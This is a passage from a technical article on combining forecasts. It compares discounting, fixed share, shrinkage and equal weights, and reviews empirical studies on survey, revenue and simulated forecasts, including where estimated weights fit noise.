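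According to Yusupova and colleagues, the code of Koop and Korobilis, who brought the method to inflation forecasting, sets the constant to 10⁻²⁰, while Catania and Nonejad's package leaves it out. Two studies with the same forgetting factor can therefore have very different effective memories after a break, so reporting the forgetting factor alone does not fully describe the setting.

Another way to let a weak model return is to drop it and add it back later. Onorante and Raftery did this when forecasting euro-area growth because there were too many possible regression models to run them all. Each quarter they kept only models whose weight was above a set fraction of the highest weight, then added every model that differed from a kept one by a single variable. They estimate that keeping 1,000 models out of about 34 million makes the calculation roughly 150 times faster. A dropped model can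 return only if it resembles one that is doing well. This is a reasonable condition for regressions but has no obvious counterpart for human forecasters.

### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, handle changes in forecasters' skill without discounting past losses. They compare the combination with the best sequence of forecasters that may switch from one to another a limited number of times. Their fixed-share method, as Sancetta describes it, has two steps in each period. The first multiplies each weight by exp(−η × newest loss), as in the undiscounted rule. The second takes a fraction ε of each forecaster's weight and divides it equally among the others.

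Fixed share changes the stored weights, so the mixing carries forward, whereas the minimum weight described earlier mixes in equal weights only when making the forecast and leaves the record unchanged. The constant c has nearly the same effect as fixed share, since adding 0.001/K to every probability amounts to mixing in about 0.1% of equal weights per period. However, Yusupova and colleagues point out that the user can't control the exact proportion.

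Under the log score, regret against the single best of K forecasters is at most ln K however long the record, as Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note. That is 2.3 for ten forecasters. The limit is higher when the comparison is with a sequence of forecasters that switches k times over T periods. Herbster and Warmuth's limit for that case grows in proportion to k ln K + k ln(T/k). Roughly, the first term comes from not knowing which forecaster to switch to, and the second from not knowing when.

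Sancetta's more detailed version gives a limit of about 45 for ten forecasters, 1,000 periods, five switches and ε = 0.005. That is 0.045 per forecast, which means giving the actual outcome about 4% less probability than the best sequence did. Setting ε ten times too low raises the limit to 52, and setting it ten times too high raises it to 79. Sancetta also runs several values of ε side by side and weights them by their results. The same approach applies to memory lengths.

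Fixed share and discounting can look almost the same or very different, depending on how much the forecasters differ in skill. An example is a pair of forecasters combined using the log score and η = 1, where one is steadily better by 0.05 or by 0.5 per period until they swap roles.

| Advantage per period | Method | Weight of the better forecaster | Periods to overtake after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
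| 0.05 | Discounting, γ = 0.98 | 0.92 | 34 |
| 0.05 | Fixed share, ε = 0.005 | 0.91 | 35 |
| 0.5 | Discounting, γ = 0.98 | over 0.9999 | 34 |
| 0.5 | Fixed share, ε = 0.005 | 0.99 | 8 |

When two forecasters swap skill levels, discounting always takes one half-life to reverse their ranking, because a larger skill gap builds a larger lead but also erodes it faster. Fixed share limits the lead, so the ranking reverses quickly after a large swap and slowly after a small one. This makes fixed share more sensible if skill changes abruptly and by a lot. The two methods work about equally well when differences are small, as they are in most surveys, so the choice of method probably matters less there than the choice of its constant.

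Both approaches can have higher regret when the best forecaster changes. Gokcesu and Kozat prove a minimum worst-case regret for any combining method. For ten forecasters, losses between 0 and 1, and 1,000 periods, their formula gives at least 19 against the single best forecaster and at least 47 against the best sequence with five switches. One of their algorithms mixes in a share of equal weights that shrinks as 1/(t + 1) in period t, instead of a constant share. ConfHedge, which Yusupova and colleagues use in place of the forgetting factor and c, also shrinks the share. It sets its learning rate from past losses and has no constants for the user to choose, and its limit on regret does not require the losses to have a known maximum.

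*Strongly adaptive* methods have low regret over every stretch of consecutive periods, not just over the whole record. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026) shows that discounted regret is a weighted average of the regrets over the latest period, the latest two, the latest three and so on. For a constant discount factor γ, the regret over the latest n periods has weight (1 − γ)γ^(n−1), and the average length is 1/(1 − γ), or 50 periods at γ = 0.98. A method with low regret over every recent stretch therefore has low discounted regret for every discount factor at once, without tuning.

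## How do weights come to fit noise in recent results?

Weights based on past scores are estimates, so they reflect luck as well as skill. Unequal weights usually bring only small gains, and the noise in the weights can easily cause a larger loss.

### How much is there to gain?

Suppose two unbiased forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weights are 0.545 and 0.455, and they give a combined error variance of 0.545. Equal weights give 0.550, so knowing the two variances exactly reduces the combined variance by 0.8%.

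Telling which forecaster is better takes a long record. The average of n squared errors has a standard error of √(2/n) times the true variance, so the gap between these two forecasters' averages has a standard error of √(4.88/n). For the true gap of 0.2 to be twice that standard error, n must be 488, which is almost two years of daily scores or 122 years of quarterly ones.

In theory, the gain can be very large, since two forecasters whose errors are always equal and opposite would give a perfect forecast when combined. But Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, compared 1,229 pairs of economic growth forecasters in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found only one pair with negatively correlated errors. Few pairs had a correlation below 0.4, and the two members of a pair usually had similar error variances.

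Elliott then calculated the largest possible gain over the simple average for forecasters with equal error variances, no negative correlations and no negative weights. The simple average's squared error can be up to 11% higher than that of the best weights with three forecasters, and up to 25% higher with four. The gap is largest when two forecasters make independent errors and the others add nothing to them, so the best weights are a half each for those two. If the errors of those two have a correlation of 0.4, the 11% shrinks to under 5%.

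Optimal weights usually improve on a simple average by much less than they do in the worst case. In *Combining Forecasts: On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights*, Elliott and Liao (2025) drew error correlations at random under the same restrictions and found that the vast majority of gains were below 5%. They compared these gains with the accuracy lost by estimating the weights by regression, which is roughly (K − 1)/T for K forecasters and T past outcomes. For seven forecasters, that loss is 6% with 100 outcomes and 3% with 200. Nearly all the possible gains were smaller than the loss with 100 outcomes, and 90% were smaller with 200.

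### What noisy weights cost

The cost is easiest to see when the forecasters are equally good. If each has an error variance of 1 and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the combined error is

ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σw²,

where Σw² is the sum of the squared weights. Weights can't affect the first part, which comes from errors that all the forecasters share. The second part is smallest when the weights are equal.

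With five forecasters and ρ = 0.6, equal weights give a variance of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Suppose lucky streaks lead to weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squared weights then sum to 0.28 and the variance is 0.712, about 5% higher. If the errors were independent, the same weights would give a variance 40% higher than equal weights.

Some rules produce weights like these even when the forecasters' records are almost identical. For example, weights inversely proportional to rank are always 0.44, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.09 for five forecasters. These weights also lose about 5% when ρ = 0.6. In Elliott and Liao's simulations, where all forecasters had the same error variance, rank-based weights did worse than equal weights. Weights inversely proportional to each forecaster's past squared error, estimated from 100 outcomes, did almost exactly as well as equal weights.

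The sum of the squared weights equals 1/K plus the sum of the squared deviations from equal weights. Weights that are twice as far from equal therefore do four times as much harm, while small random movements in the weights do little.

### Explaining the forecast combination puzzle

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the simple average can beat theoretically better weights because those weights are estimated with error from limited data. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) formalize this argument in *The forecast combination puzzle*.

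The usual derivation of the best weights treats them as fixed numbers. Claeskens and colleagues treat them as random because they depend on past data that could have turned out differently. Let w be the weight on forecast y₁, and 1 − w the weight on y₂. If the noise in w is independent of the current forecasts, the variance of the combined error is the usual formula, evaluated at the average value of w, plus

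var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂).

This term is zero for equal weights because they don't have to be estimated. With estimated weights, it can make the combination worse than the simple average, or even worse than one of the original forecasts. If w and the forecasts depend on the same data, the combination can also be biased even when neither forecast is.

In the example with variances of 1 and 1.2, var(y₁ − y₂) is 2.2. If the errors are normally distributed and skill doesn't change, weights inverse to discounted squared errors have a var(w) of about 0.25/(n + 1), where n is the effective sample size. The table shows the product of these two variances added to 0.545, the variance under the best weights.

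| γ | Effective sample size | Combined error variance | Compared with equal weights (0.550) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.600 | 9% worse |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.573 | 4% worse |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.559 | 1.7% worse |
| 0.98 | 99 | 0.551 | 0.2% worse |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.548 | 0.3% better |

The estimated weights break even at an effective sample size of about 120, where the gap in skill is about one standard error. Telling the forecasters apart at two standard errors takes 488 scores, about four times as many. Weighting can therefore help on average before anyone could say with confidence who is better, but here the gain from waiting for more scores is tiny.

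Claeskens and colleagues also simulated two forecasters of the same series, estimating the weights from 30 observations and running each case a million times. They compared equal weights with inverse-variance weights and with "optimal" weights, which also use the estimated correlation between the errors. The table shows the variance of the combined forecast's error.

| True error variances of the two forecasters | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights | Estimated optimal weights |
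|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 and 1.19 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 1.96 and 1.49 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 5.26 and 2.32 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the forecasters are equally good, inverse-variance weights perform almost as well as equal weights, while the optimal weights perform more than 3% worse. When one forecaster's variance is more than twice the other's, both methods beat equal weights by about 15%. The puzzle therefore applies to forecasters of similar skill. Ignoring the correlation is a good choice in the first two cases and does little harm in the third, which supports scoring each forecaster separately.

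Weights that fit noise perform well on the data used to set them. Elliott took 9,015 groups of three participants in the US survey, estimated optimal weights on the first two-thirds of each group's shared record, and tested them on the rest. The estimated weights always beat the simple average on the first part, because the calculation guarantees it, but did worse than it on the second part in 64% of the groups. The groups overlap heavily, so this is much weaker evidence than 9,015 separate tests would be.

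Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) offer a rival explanation in *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*. They prove that in large samples, the variability in a combination's performance comes almost entirely from estimating the forecasting models, with no first-order contribution from the weights. This fits the quadratic effect described above, since the loss curve is flat near the best weights and a small error in them raises the loss roughly in proportion to its square. But with a few dozen scores, that increase can still exceed the possible gain from weighting.

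Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, add that the usual statistical tests may need very large samples to show that estimated weights beat equal ones, even when the best weights are far from equal. Some studies that report no significant gain may therefore have missed a real one. This is a better explanation for studies that find no gain than for those in which estimated weights do worse than equal ones. They propose estimating the models and the weights together, which someone combining other people's forecasts cannot do.

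### Choosing the settings by backtest

The choice of settings can also fit noise. A backtest runs the whole scheme on past data to see how it would have done. Picking the best of many discount factors, update windows and learning rates in a backtest fits the settings to the noise in that history, even if every weight uses only earlier scores.

Five discount factors, four update windows and five learning rates make 100 combinations. Suppose each one's measured advantage over equal weights is pure luck. If the results were independent, the best of the 100 would lead equal weights by 2.5 standard errors on average, and the best of ten by 1.5. Similar settings give similar results, so the actual lead is smaller. If the correlation between any two settings' results is 0.9, the best of 100 leads by about 0.8 standard errors on average.

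*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes two tools from finance for this problem. One is the minimum backtest length, which is how much data a search needs before its best result is informative. Because the effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the record's length, a search over 100 independent settings needs about 2.7 times as much data as a search over ten to keep the best setting's expected gain from luck the same.

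The other tool is the probability of backtest overfitting, the chance that the setting with the best results on one part of the data ranks below the median on the rest. If past results don't help identify the best setting, this probability is about 50%. A common way to estimate it is to cut the record into blocks, choose the best setting on half of them, rank it on the other half, and repeat for every way of dividing the blocks. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) applied this method and found that choosing the best past performer added value, so backtests can sometimes help. But some of the divisions use later blocks to choose settings for earlier ones, so the method can't replace a test that runs forward in time.

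A sound test of a weighting scheme has four parts:

1. Choose the settings on the earlier data, then fix them and score the scheme once on the later data.
2. At each date, use only the outcomes that people knew at the time, before later revisions.
3. Include equal weights and an undiscounted record among the options.
4. Report how every setting did on the later data, including the ones not chosen.

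Reporting results for the whole grid helps readers judge whether a good result is luck. If a discount factor of 0.95 does well while 0.94 and 0.96 do badly, the good result is probably an accident. If everything from 0.95 to 0.99 beats equal weights by a similar amount, the exact choice matters little and the gain is more believable. Changing the settings after seeing results on the later data makes that data part of the search.

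Repeating a run does not remove the need for this separation. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of trading programs built on large language models, gives the example of FinMem, whose risk setting was chosen because it had the highest return during the test itself. FinMem's developers also ran five trials and a significance test, but neither corrects for choosing the setting this way. Dong's search for the best dynABE settings had the same flaw.

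### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is shrinkage, which moves the estimated weights part of the way toward equal ones. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) describes the usual form, a linear mix of estimated and equal weights set by one number between 0 and 1. Blanc and Setzer (2020) explain in *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* that equal weights minimize the error from estimation but do not account for the error from not responding to the data. Shrinkage balances these two errors.

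A mix halfway between estimated and equal weights is a good starting point because the error variance added by a weight's deviation from its best value grows with the square of that deviation. If the noise in the estimated weights averages out to zero, moving them halfway to equal weights removes three-quarters of the error variance that the noise adds and keeps three-quarters of the possible gain. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.2, the halfway mix has an error variance of 0.548 at γ = 0.98, slightly better than the estimated weights (0.551) and equal weights (0.550). At γ = 0.8, its error variance is 0.560, worse than with equal weights but much better than with the estimated weights (0.600).

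Mixing equal weights with the best weights adds more error when forecasters really differ in accuracy. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 4, a mix halfway between the best weights and equal ones has an error variance of 0.91, against 0.80 for the best weights.

Methods that choose weights by minimizing past loss can add a penalty on the sum of squared weights. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) points out that when weights are non-negative and sum to one, this penalty is smallest at equal weights, so it pulls the weights toward the simple average rather than toward zero. Penalizing the sum of their absolute values would do nothing, because that sum is always one. The paper combined 90 methods of forecasting large losses on the FTSE 100 share index, and the penalty made the weights vary much less from method to method.

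Shrinkage does not guarantee an improvement. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, combined 119 simple forecasts of each of five US economic series. Combining them with ordinary regression weights gave mean squared errors 14% to 106% higher than the simple average, depending on the series and horizon. Their method starts from the simple average and adds the individual forecasts' deviations from it, with penalties that limit how much the estimates follow noise. Its best version for one price index had an error 17% lower than the simple average one month ahead. For industrial production two months ahead, four versions of the method ranged from 1.5% better to 15% worse. Most of the gains were gone by three months. Reporting only the best version for each series would greatly overstate the gains.

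The minimum weight described earlier is the same linear mix, because it mixes in a share ε of equal weights. Applying ε = 0.3 to the weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 reduces the extra error they cause from about 5% to 2.3%. However, even a hopeless forecaster always keeps some weight.

With exponential weights, a lower learning rate η also reduces how much the weights fit noise. Suppose five forecasters are each right 55% of the time, their hits have a correlation of 0.4, their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and γ = 0.98. Luck alone then typically moves each one's discounted total by about two hits relative to the others. Compared with equal weights, the resulting weights raise the combined forecast's error variance by around 7% at η = 0.5, but by less than 0.5% at η = 0.1. The lower rate also gives less extra weight to forecasters with real skill. A forecaster whose hit rate is 5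 percentage points higher than a single rival's gets a weight of about 0.78 at η = 0.5 and 0.56 at η = 0.1.

A longer memory also makes the weights less noisy, but slower to respond when skill changes. Its effect overlaps with those of shrinkage and a lower learning rate, so using all three can easily bring the combined forecast close to the simple average by accident. It is probably better to choose a memory long enough to give a usable record, then control the remaining noise with shrinkage or the learning rate.

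Elliott instead proposes averaging only some of the forecasters, with equal weights. His method tries every subset with at least two members and keeps the one with the smallest past error. In the groups of three from the US survey, it was rarely the best or the worst of three methods.

| Method | Best of the three | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated optimal weights | 28% of groups | 59% |
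| Simple average | 45% | 29% |
| Best subset | 27% | 12% |

Picking a subset can also fit noise. In one of Elliott and Liao's simulations with eight forecasters, six were near copies of each other, and averaging a chosen subset reduced squared error by 12% compared with the simple average. When seven of the eight deserved equal weight, the subset method was 5% worse than the simple average.

### Using today's disagreement as well as past scores

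The remedies so far use only past results. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, also use the spread of the current forecasts. Their method chooses the weights that minimize

f(Σ wᵢ² × (forecastᵢ − average)²) + λ × (distance of the weights from the prior weights).

Here f either leaves the first term unchanged or takes its logarithm, and λ is a tuning constant unrelated to the decay rate. The first term reduces the weight of forecasters whose forecasts are far from today's average. The second pulls the weights toward prior weights based on each forecaster's past errors, and the weights approach these prior weights as λ grows.

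Suppose four forecasters predict inflation of 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.4% and 3.8%, for an average of 2.5%. The table uses the version without the logarithm, with distance measured as the sum of squared differences.

| Setting | Weights, in the same order | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.50% |
| λ = 0 (past results ignored) | 0.02, 0.04, 0.94, 0.01 | 2.38% |
| λ = 1, equal prior weights | 0.24, 0.28, 0.35, 0.13 | 2.33% |
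| λ = 1, prior weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.22, 0.26, 0.32, 0.20 | 2.44% |

At λ = 0, nearly all the weight goes to the forecaster closest to the average, so the result stays close to the simple average even though the weights are extremely unequal. At λ = 1, the outlier gets about half of an equal share, but a good record restores some of the lost weight. This matters because, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, a forecaster who disagrees with the group may know something the others don't.

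Su and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first came from the M5 competition, in which teams predicted 28 days of Walmart sales. They used the first 21 days to set the weights and λ, and the last seven to test them, on 154 series of total sales by store, department and so on. The second was the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025. For each quarter, they tuned λ on the previous 16 quarters and scored the forecasts against the first published figures, which avoids rewarding forecasters for agreeing with later revisions.

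The table shows the size of the errors, scaled by those of a forecast that repeats the last value. The survey figures average forecasts for the current quarter and the next one.

| Method | Walmart sales, 15 teams | GDP growth | Change in unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues' method | 0.335 | 1.054 | 1.662 | 0.954 |
| Simple average | 0.351 | 1.098 | 1.763 | 0.979 |
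| Inverse-variance weights | 0.348 | 1.102 | 1.690 | 1.016 |
| Weights that also use a common error correlation | 0.343 | 1.104 | 1.771 | 1.001 |
| Regression weights | 0.935 | 1.886 | 2.946 | 1.399 |

Their method had the smallest error in every column, beating the simple average by 2.5% to 5.7%. Weights based only on past errors helped with Walmart sales, where the same teams forecast every day, but did no better than the simple average for most of the survey forecasts. Regression weights, which can be negative or very large, performed very badly. For Walmart, the regression had to estimate about as many weights as there were days of data. Picking the team with the best recent results for each series was 13% worse than the simple average, a clear case of following noise.

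The Walmart result comes from a single week, and the 154 series are different totals of the same sales, so the very small p-values probably overstate the evidence. Su and colleagues also took the 15 teams from the top of the competition's final ranking, which depended on the same 28 days, so every method had a better pool than anyone could have picked in advance. In the survey, the advantage over the simple average was significant at the 5% level for unemployment and inflation but not for GDP growth. For inflation one quarter ahead, the errors were almost identical (1.194 and 1.197).

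The study weighted past errors equally within windows of 14 days or eight quarters, so it doesn't test discounting. The prior weights could just as easily come from discounted errors.

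## Does discounting beat equal weights in practice?

Discounting usually beats equal weights by little or not at all. In most published contests, weights based on past errors beat the simple average by a few percent at best, and a long memory worked better than a short one. Two recent studies of economic growth report gains of around 40%, but one got its largest gains without discounting, and the other apparently set its weights with hindsight.

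A scheme with discounting can beat equal weights and still do worse than the same scheme without discounting. Testing whether discounting helped therefore requires a comparison with the undiscounted version, which many studies leave out.

### The early contests

Larger tests followed Bates and Granger's work on airline passenger forecasts. In 1974, Newbold and Granger applied similar rules to 106 economic series, combining forecasts from three statistical methods. In 1983, Winkler and Makridakis used five rules to combine forecasts from ten methods for 1,001 series, and two of the rules beat the simple average. In 1986, Clemen and Winkler combined forecasts of US national output from four econometric models, and the simple average was again hard to beat.

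Van Eijk and Ghosh cite a 2006 survey by Timmermann, which reported that combinations based on rolling windows generally did best with the longest windows, of 9 or 12 periods.

In the best-known test, Stock and Watson forecast output growth in seven countries with quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, making a separate forecast from each of up to 73 predictors per country. The individual forecasts were unstable over time and on average did worse than an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past values. Combinations often beat the autoregression. Stock and Watson tried several discount factors alongside the plain mean, and the combinations that responded least to recent performance did best.

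They found this hard to explain with the theory of combining forecasts in a stable environment. Perhaps a predictor's recent record did little to predict its next results, as with the COVID-19 case forecasts described earlier.

### Revenue forecasts for 23 technology companies

Van Eijk and Ghosh ran one of the few tests that compare several decay rates directly. They took the 25 technology companies with the highest market value at the time of the research, dropped two with short histories, and collected analysts' revenue forecasts for the 36 quarters from 2015 to 2023. They estimated the weights on 12 quarters, forecast the next one, and moved forward a quarter at a time, which gave 24 test quarters per company, or 552 predictions for each method. Analysts received a weight only if they had forecast the coming quarter and at least 90% of the previous 12.

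They scored the results in two ways. The hit rate is the share of quarters in which a method scored a hit, with the consensus (the plain average of all the analysts) as the reference value. The win rate is the share of quarters in which the combined forecast was closer to actual revenue than the consensus. A win rate above 50% means the combined forecast beat equal weights more often than not. The win rate ignores the size of the errors, so a few large misses could outweigh many small wins.

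In one method, the weights minimized the discounted squared error. In another, they optimized smooth versions of the hit or win rate. Each method included an intercept, a constant that shifts the result up or down. Because the forecasts were in logarithms, an intercept of 0.01 in the squared-error method raises the combined forecast by about 1%.

| Decay rate λ per quarter | Latest quarter's share | Effective sample size (quarters) | Hit rate, direct | Win rate, direct | Hit rate, squared error | Win rate, squared error |
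|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 12 | 83.2% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 60.5% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 7.3 | 82.2% | 71.6% | 80.6% | 61.2% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.1 | 79.7% | 68.1% | 79.7% | 61.2% |
| 0.75 | 53% | 2.8 | 75.5% | 66.8% | 79.7% | 62.0% |
| 1 | 63% | 2.2 | 75.2% | 65.2% | 78.8% | 60.9% |

The directly optimized methods did best with no decay and got steadily worse as the decay rate rose. The squared-error method's results barely changed with the decay rate, and the differences are within the sampling error of about two points. The lowest positive rate tested, 0.25, is already very fast decay, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.78 per quarter and a half-life of less than three quarters. The results therefore don't rule out a small benefit from slower decay, such as a discount factor of 0.95.

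### What the hit rates measure

The hit-rate method provides little information about the analysts because its predictions barely depend on how they are weighted. It sets the log-odds that revenue will beat the consensus equal to an intercept plus the weighted average of the analysts' log forecasts. The weights sum to one, so moving all the weight to an analyst whose forecast is 2% higher changes the log-odds by only 0.02 and the probability by at most half a percentage point. The predicted probability depends almost entirely on the intercept, and fitting the intercept makes the average predicted probability equal to the discounted share of past quarters in which the company beat the consensus.

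With no decay, the method predicts a beat if the company beat the consensus in most of the last 12 quarters. At λ = 0.75 or 1, the latest quarter has more than half the weight, so the method nearly always predicts a repeat of the last result. Consistent with this, the hit rates at those two settings are identical for 21 of the 23 companies.

This also explains why the hit rate falls from 83% to 75%. Suppose a company beats the consensus in 21 of 24 quarters, with three isolated misses. Always predicting a beat is wrong three times, for a hit rate of 87.5%. Repeating the last result is wrong six times, once at each miss and once just after it, which lowers the hit rate to 75%. Accenture, Analog Devices, Applied Materials and Microsoft have these two rates at λ = 0 and λ = 1. For ten of the 23 companies, the number of wrong calls doubles from λ = 0 to λ = 1.

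Only the payroll company ADP had a higher hit rate at λ = 1 (83.3%) than with no decay (66.7%), presumably because its beats and misses came in long runs.

The paper does not report the hit rate of always predicting a beat, but its results allow a rough estimate. One benchmark predicts that revenue will equal the figure from the same quarter a year earlier. For a growing company this is below the consensus, so the benchmark almost always predicts a miss. Its hit rate was only 28.1%, so the opposite predictions would have been right 71.9% of the time. The hit rate with no decay was 83.2%, and those predictions were probably mostly beats, because most of these companies had probably beaten the consensus in a majority of the previous 12 quarters throughout the test. Always predicting a beat would therefore have been right between 72% and 83% of the time, and probably about 80%.

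None of the hit rates in the table is clearly better than that. Salesforce and KLA score 100% under every method and decay rate, which means they beat the consensus in all 24 quarters. Choosing the companies by market value at the time of the research probably contributed to these streaks, because companies whose revenue keeps exceeding expectations tend to become large. Van Eijk and Ghosh compare their results with the 66% that a commercial revenue forecaster reports, but that figure covers undisclosed companies, which might have beaten the consensus less often.

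### Win rates and the estimated decay rate

The intercept probably explains much of the win rate as well. In the last test quarter for Cisco, ten analysts qualified for a weight. With no decay, the method that optimized the win rate gave them nearly equal weights, between 0.096 and 0.105, and set the intercept at 0.008. This forecast is roughly the simple average raised by 0.8%, which beats the consensus whenever revenue exceeds the consensus by more than about 0.4%. In the same quarter, the squared-error method gave all the weight to a single analyst.

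Van Eijk and Ghosh report that the same contrast was typical of other companies. The method with nearly equal weights won 71.9% of the time, and the one that relied on a few analysts won 60.5%. These results seem to support equal weights plus a correction for a consensus that is usually too low, although the optimizer started from equal weights and may not have moved far from them. The comparison also lacks a simple average with the same kind of intercept.

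A third, Bayesian method had a hit rate of 82.4% and a win rate of 62.7%. It estimated λ from the data, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The posterior distribution (the range of plausible values of λ after seeing the data) peaked near zero, with a mean of about 0.10. Van Eijk and Ghosh conclude that the evidence for discounting revenue forecasts is weak.

That conclusion may be right, but the posterior hardly supports it. The posterior means for the 23 companies all lie between 0.0982 and 0.0986, which is far too similar for estimates from 23 different histories. The formula of the model is the likely cause:

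1. The model gives each past quarter an error variance of σ²/p, where p is that quarter's share of the total weight.
2. The likelihood therefore includes the square root of the product of the 12 shares.
3. Shares that sum to one have their largest product when they are equal, so this term favors λ = 0 whatever the revenue figures are.

This term alone gives a posterior mean of 0.098 and a standard deviation of 0.076, the same as the paper's estimates. The prior on σ² keeps the revenue data from outweighing it. That prior adds 0.1 to half the weighted average squared error, which would be only about 0.0005 with typical errors of 3%. The posterior is therefore almost no evidence about whether old results should count less.

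### Simulated forecasters whose skill changes

*The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments* (Zhao, 2015) simulates forecasters because real data can't show how a scheme responds to a known change in skill. Each forecast error consists of a shock shared by all forecasters, usually with a variance of 1, and an individual part whose size depends on the forecaster. Each simulation has 5 or 30 forecasters and runs for 300 periods, and the combined forecasts start in period 61.

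One of the methods weights forecasters by the inverse of their average squared error over the last 24 or 60 periods. These windows correspond to discount factors of about 0.92 and 0.97 by the conversion given earlier. The table shows this method's squared error divided by that of the simple average, so values below 1 mean the weighted forecast was more accurate. In all five cases, the individual error variances range from 0.1 to 6.5.

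| What changes | 5 forecasters, window of 24 | 5 forecasters, window of 60 | 30 forecasters, window of 24 | 30 forecasters, window of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill is constant, with occasional large shocks to everyone | 0.938 | 0.929 | 0.982 | 0.979 |
| Everyone's skill changes abruptly once | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Everyone's skill changes abruptly three times | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
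| Everyone's skill changes gradually | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.981 |
| Good and poor forecasters gradually swap places | 1.011 | 0.995 | 1.004 | 0.998 |

Inverse-error weights usually beat the simple average, by up to 9% with five forecasters and up to 3% with thirty. Shortening the window seldom helped. Across all the simulations with bias, changing skill, shocks or outliers, a 60-period window was more accurate than a 24-period window in 38 of 48 direct comparisons and less accurate in 7, with three ties. The 24-period window was more accurate only when skill changed abruptly, and never by more than two percentage points.

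Methods that reacted more strongly to recent performance did much worse. The most extreme, which used only the forecaster who did best in the previous period, had two to four times the squared error of the simple average in the cases above.

Zhao also tested AFTER, a family of exponential-weights methods that use all past results without discounting them. In the case with constant skill, one version had a squared error 1.225 times that of the simple average with five forecasters and 1.113 times with thirty. Knowing the best forecaster and using only that one would give almost the same ratios, 1.23 and 1.12. AFTER seems to have identified the best forecaster correctly, but relying on that forecaster was less accurate than averaging. The best of five has an average individual error variance of 1.17, compared with 0.66 for the average of all five.

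Because the individual errors are independent in this case, the ideal weights are proportional to the inverse of each forecaster's variance, so every forecaster gets some weight. This contradicts Zhao's claim that the ideal scheme would give all the weight to the forecaster with the lowest variance.

AFTER also recovered slowly from changes. In a simulation with 30 biased forecasters, the biases changed once, halfway through. The relative error of one AFTER version rose by over 30% and was still 10% above its earlier level when the simulation ended, about 120 periods after the change. The relative error of inverse-error weights rose by only 4% and returned to its earlier level. Zhao suggests occasionally resetting AFTER's weights to equal, which is a crude form of forgetting.

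Zhao tested another exponential method, by Sancetta, that never lets a forecaster's weight fall far below half of an equal share. It stayed much closer to the simple average, within about 10% in every case in the table.

### A test on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters

Zhao then applied these lessons to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Earlier work with Lahiri and Peng on the same survey had found only limited gains over the simple average. Zhao made three changes:

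- a rolling window of 20 quarters for measuring past errors;
- a reset of AFTER's weights every five years;
- five groups of forecasters with similar past errors, each averaged equally, so that the methods weight five group averages instead of 20 to 30 people.

The test covers forecasts of output growth, unemployment and two measures of inflation up to four quarters ahead, in 1968–1990 and 2000–2019. At each date it uses only the outcomes available at the time. The next table shows Zhao's results averaged over the variables and periods, again relative to the simple average.

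| Method | One quarter ahead | Two to four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse of past squared error | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sancetta's method, lower learning rate | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| AFTER, squared-error version | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| Best group in the previous period | 1.06 | 1.05 |

One quarter ahead, inverse-error weights beat the simple average for every variable and period, by 0.5% to 14%. At longer horizons they made no difference on average. AFTER's large gain one quarter ahead comes partly from one case, consumer price inflation since 2000, where it cut the squared error by 42%. At longer horizons its losses were as large as 14%.

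Weighting by past errors helped most consistently for unemployment. Since 2000, inverse-error weights reduced the squared error of unemployment forecasts by 1% to 6% at all four horizons. In Su and colleagues' study, unemployment was also the only survey variable for which inverse-variance weights beat the simple average.

Grouping seems to have mattered more than the choice of weights. Without it, the squared error of the combined forecasts was 9.1% higher on average, a larger difference than the average gain from inverse-error weights at any horizon. The evidence on memory is mixed, because lengthening the window from five years to ten slightly reduced the gains, one of the few cases in which a shorter memory did better.

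### Neural networks for US growth

The largest gains are in *From Many Models, One*, which combines forecasts of quarterly US growth from 1,000 echo state networks. These are neural networks with random, fixed internal connections, and only their final layer is fitted to data. The researchers compared the combinations over 48 quarters. The table shows squared errors relative to those from always predicting average past growth, for the network design with the lowest errors. The networks in the first pool differ only in their random connections, while those in the second also differ in two settings.

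| Method | What it remembers | Random connections only | Settings also varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Nothing | 0.730 | 0.832 |
| Inverse squared error, rolling window | Recent quarters | 0.727 | 0.802 |
| Exponential weights, constant learning rate | All quarters equally | 0.688 | 0.630 |
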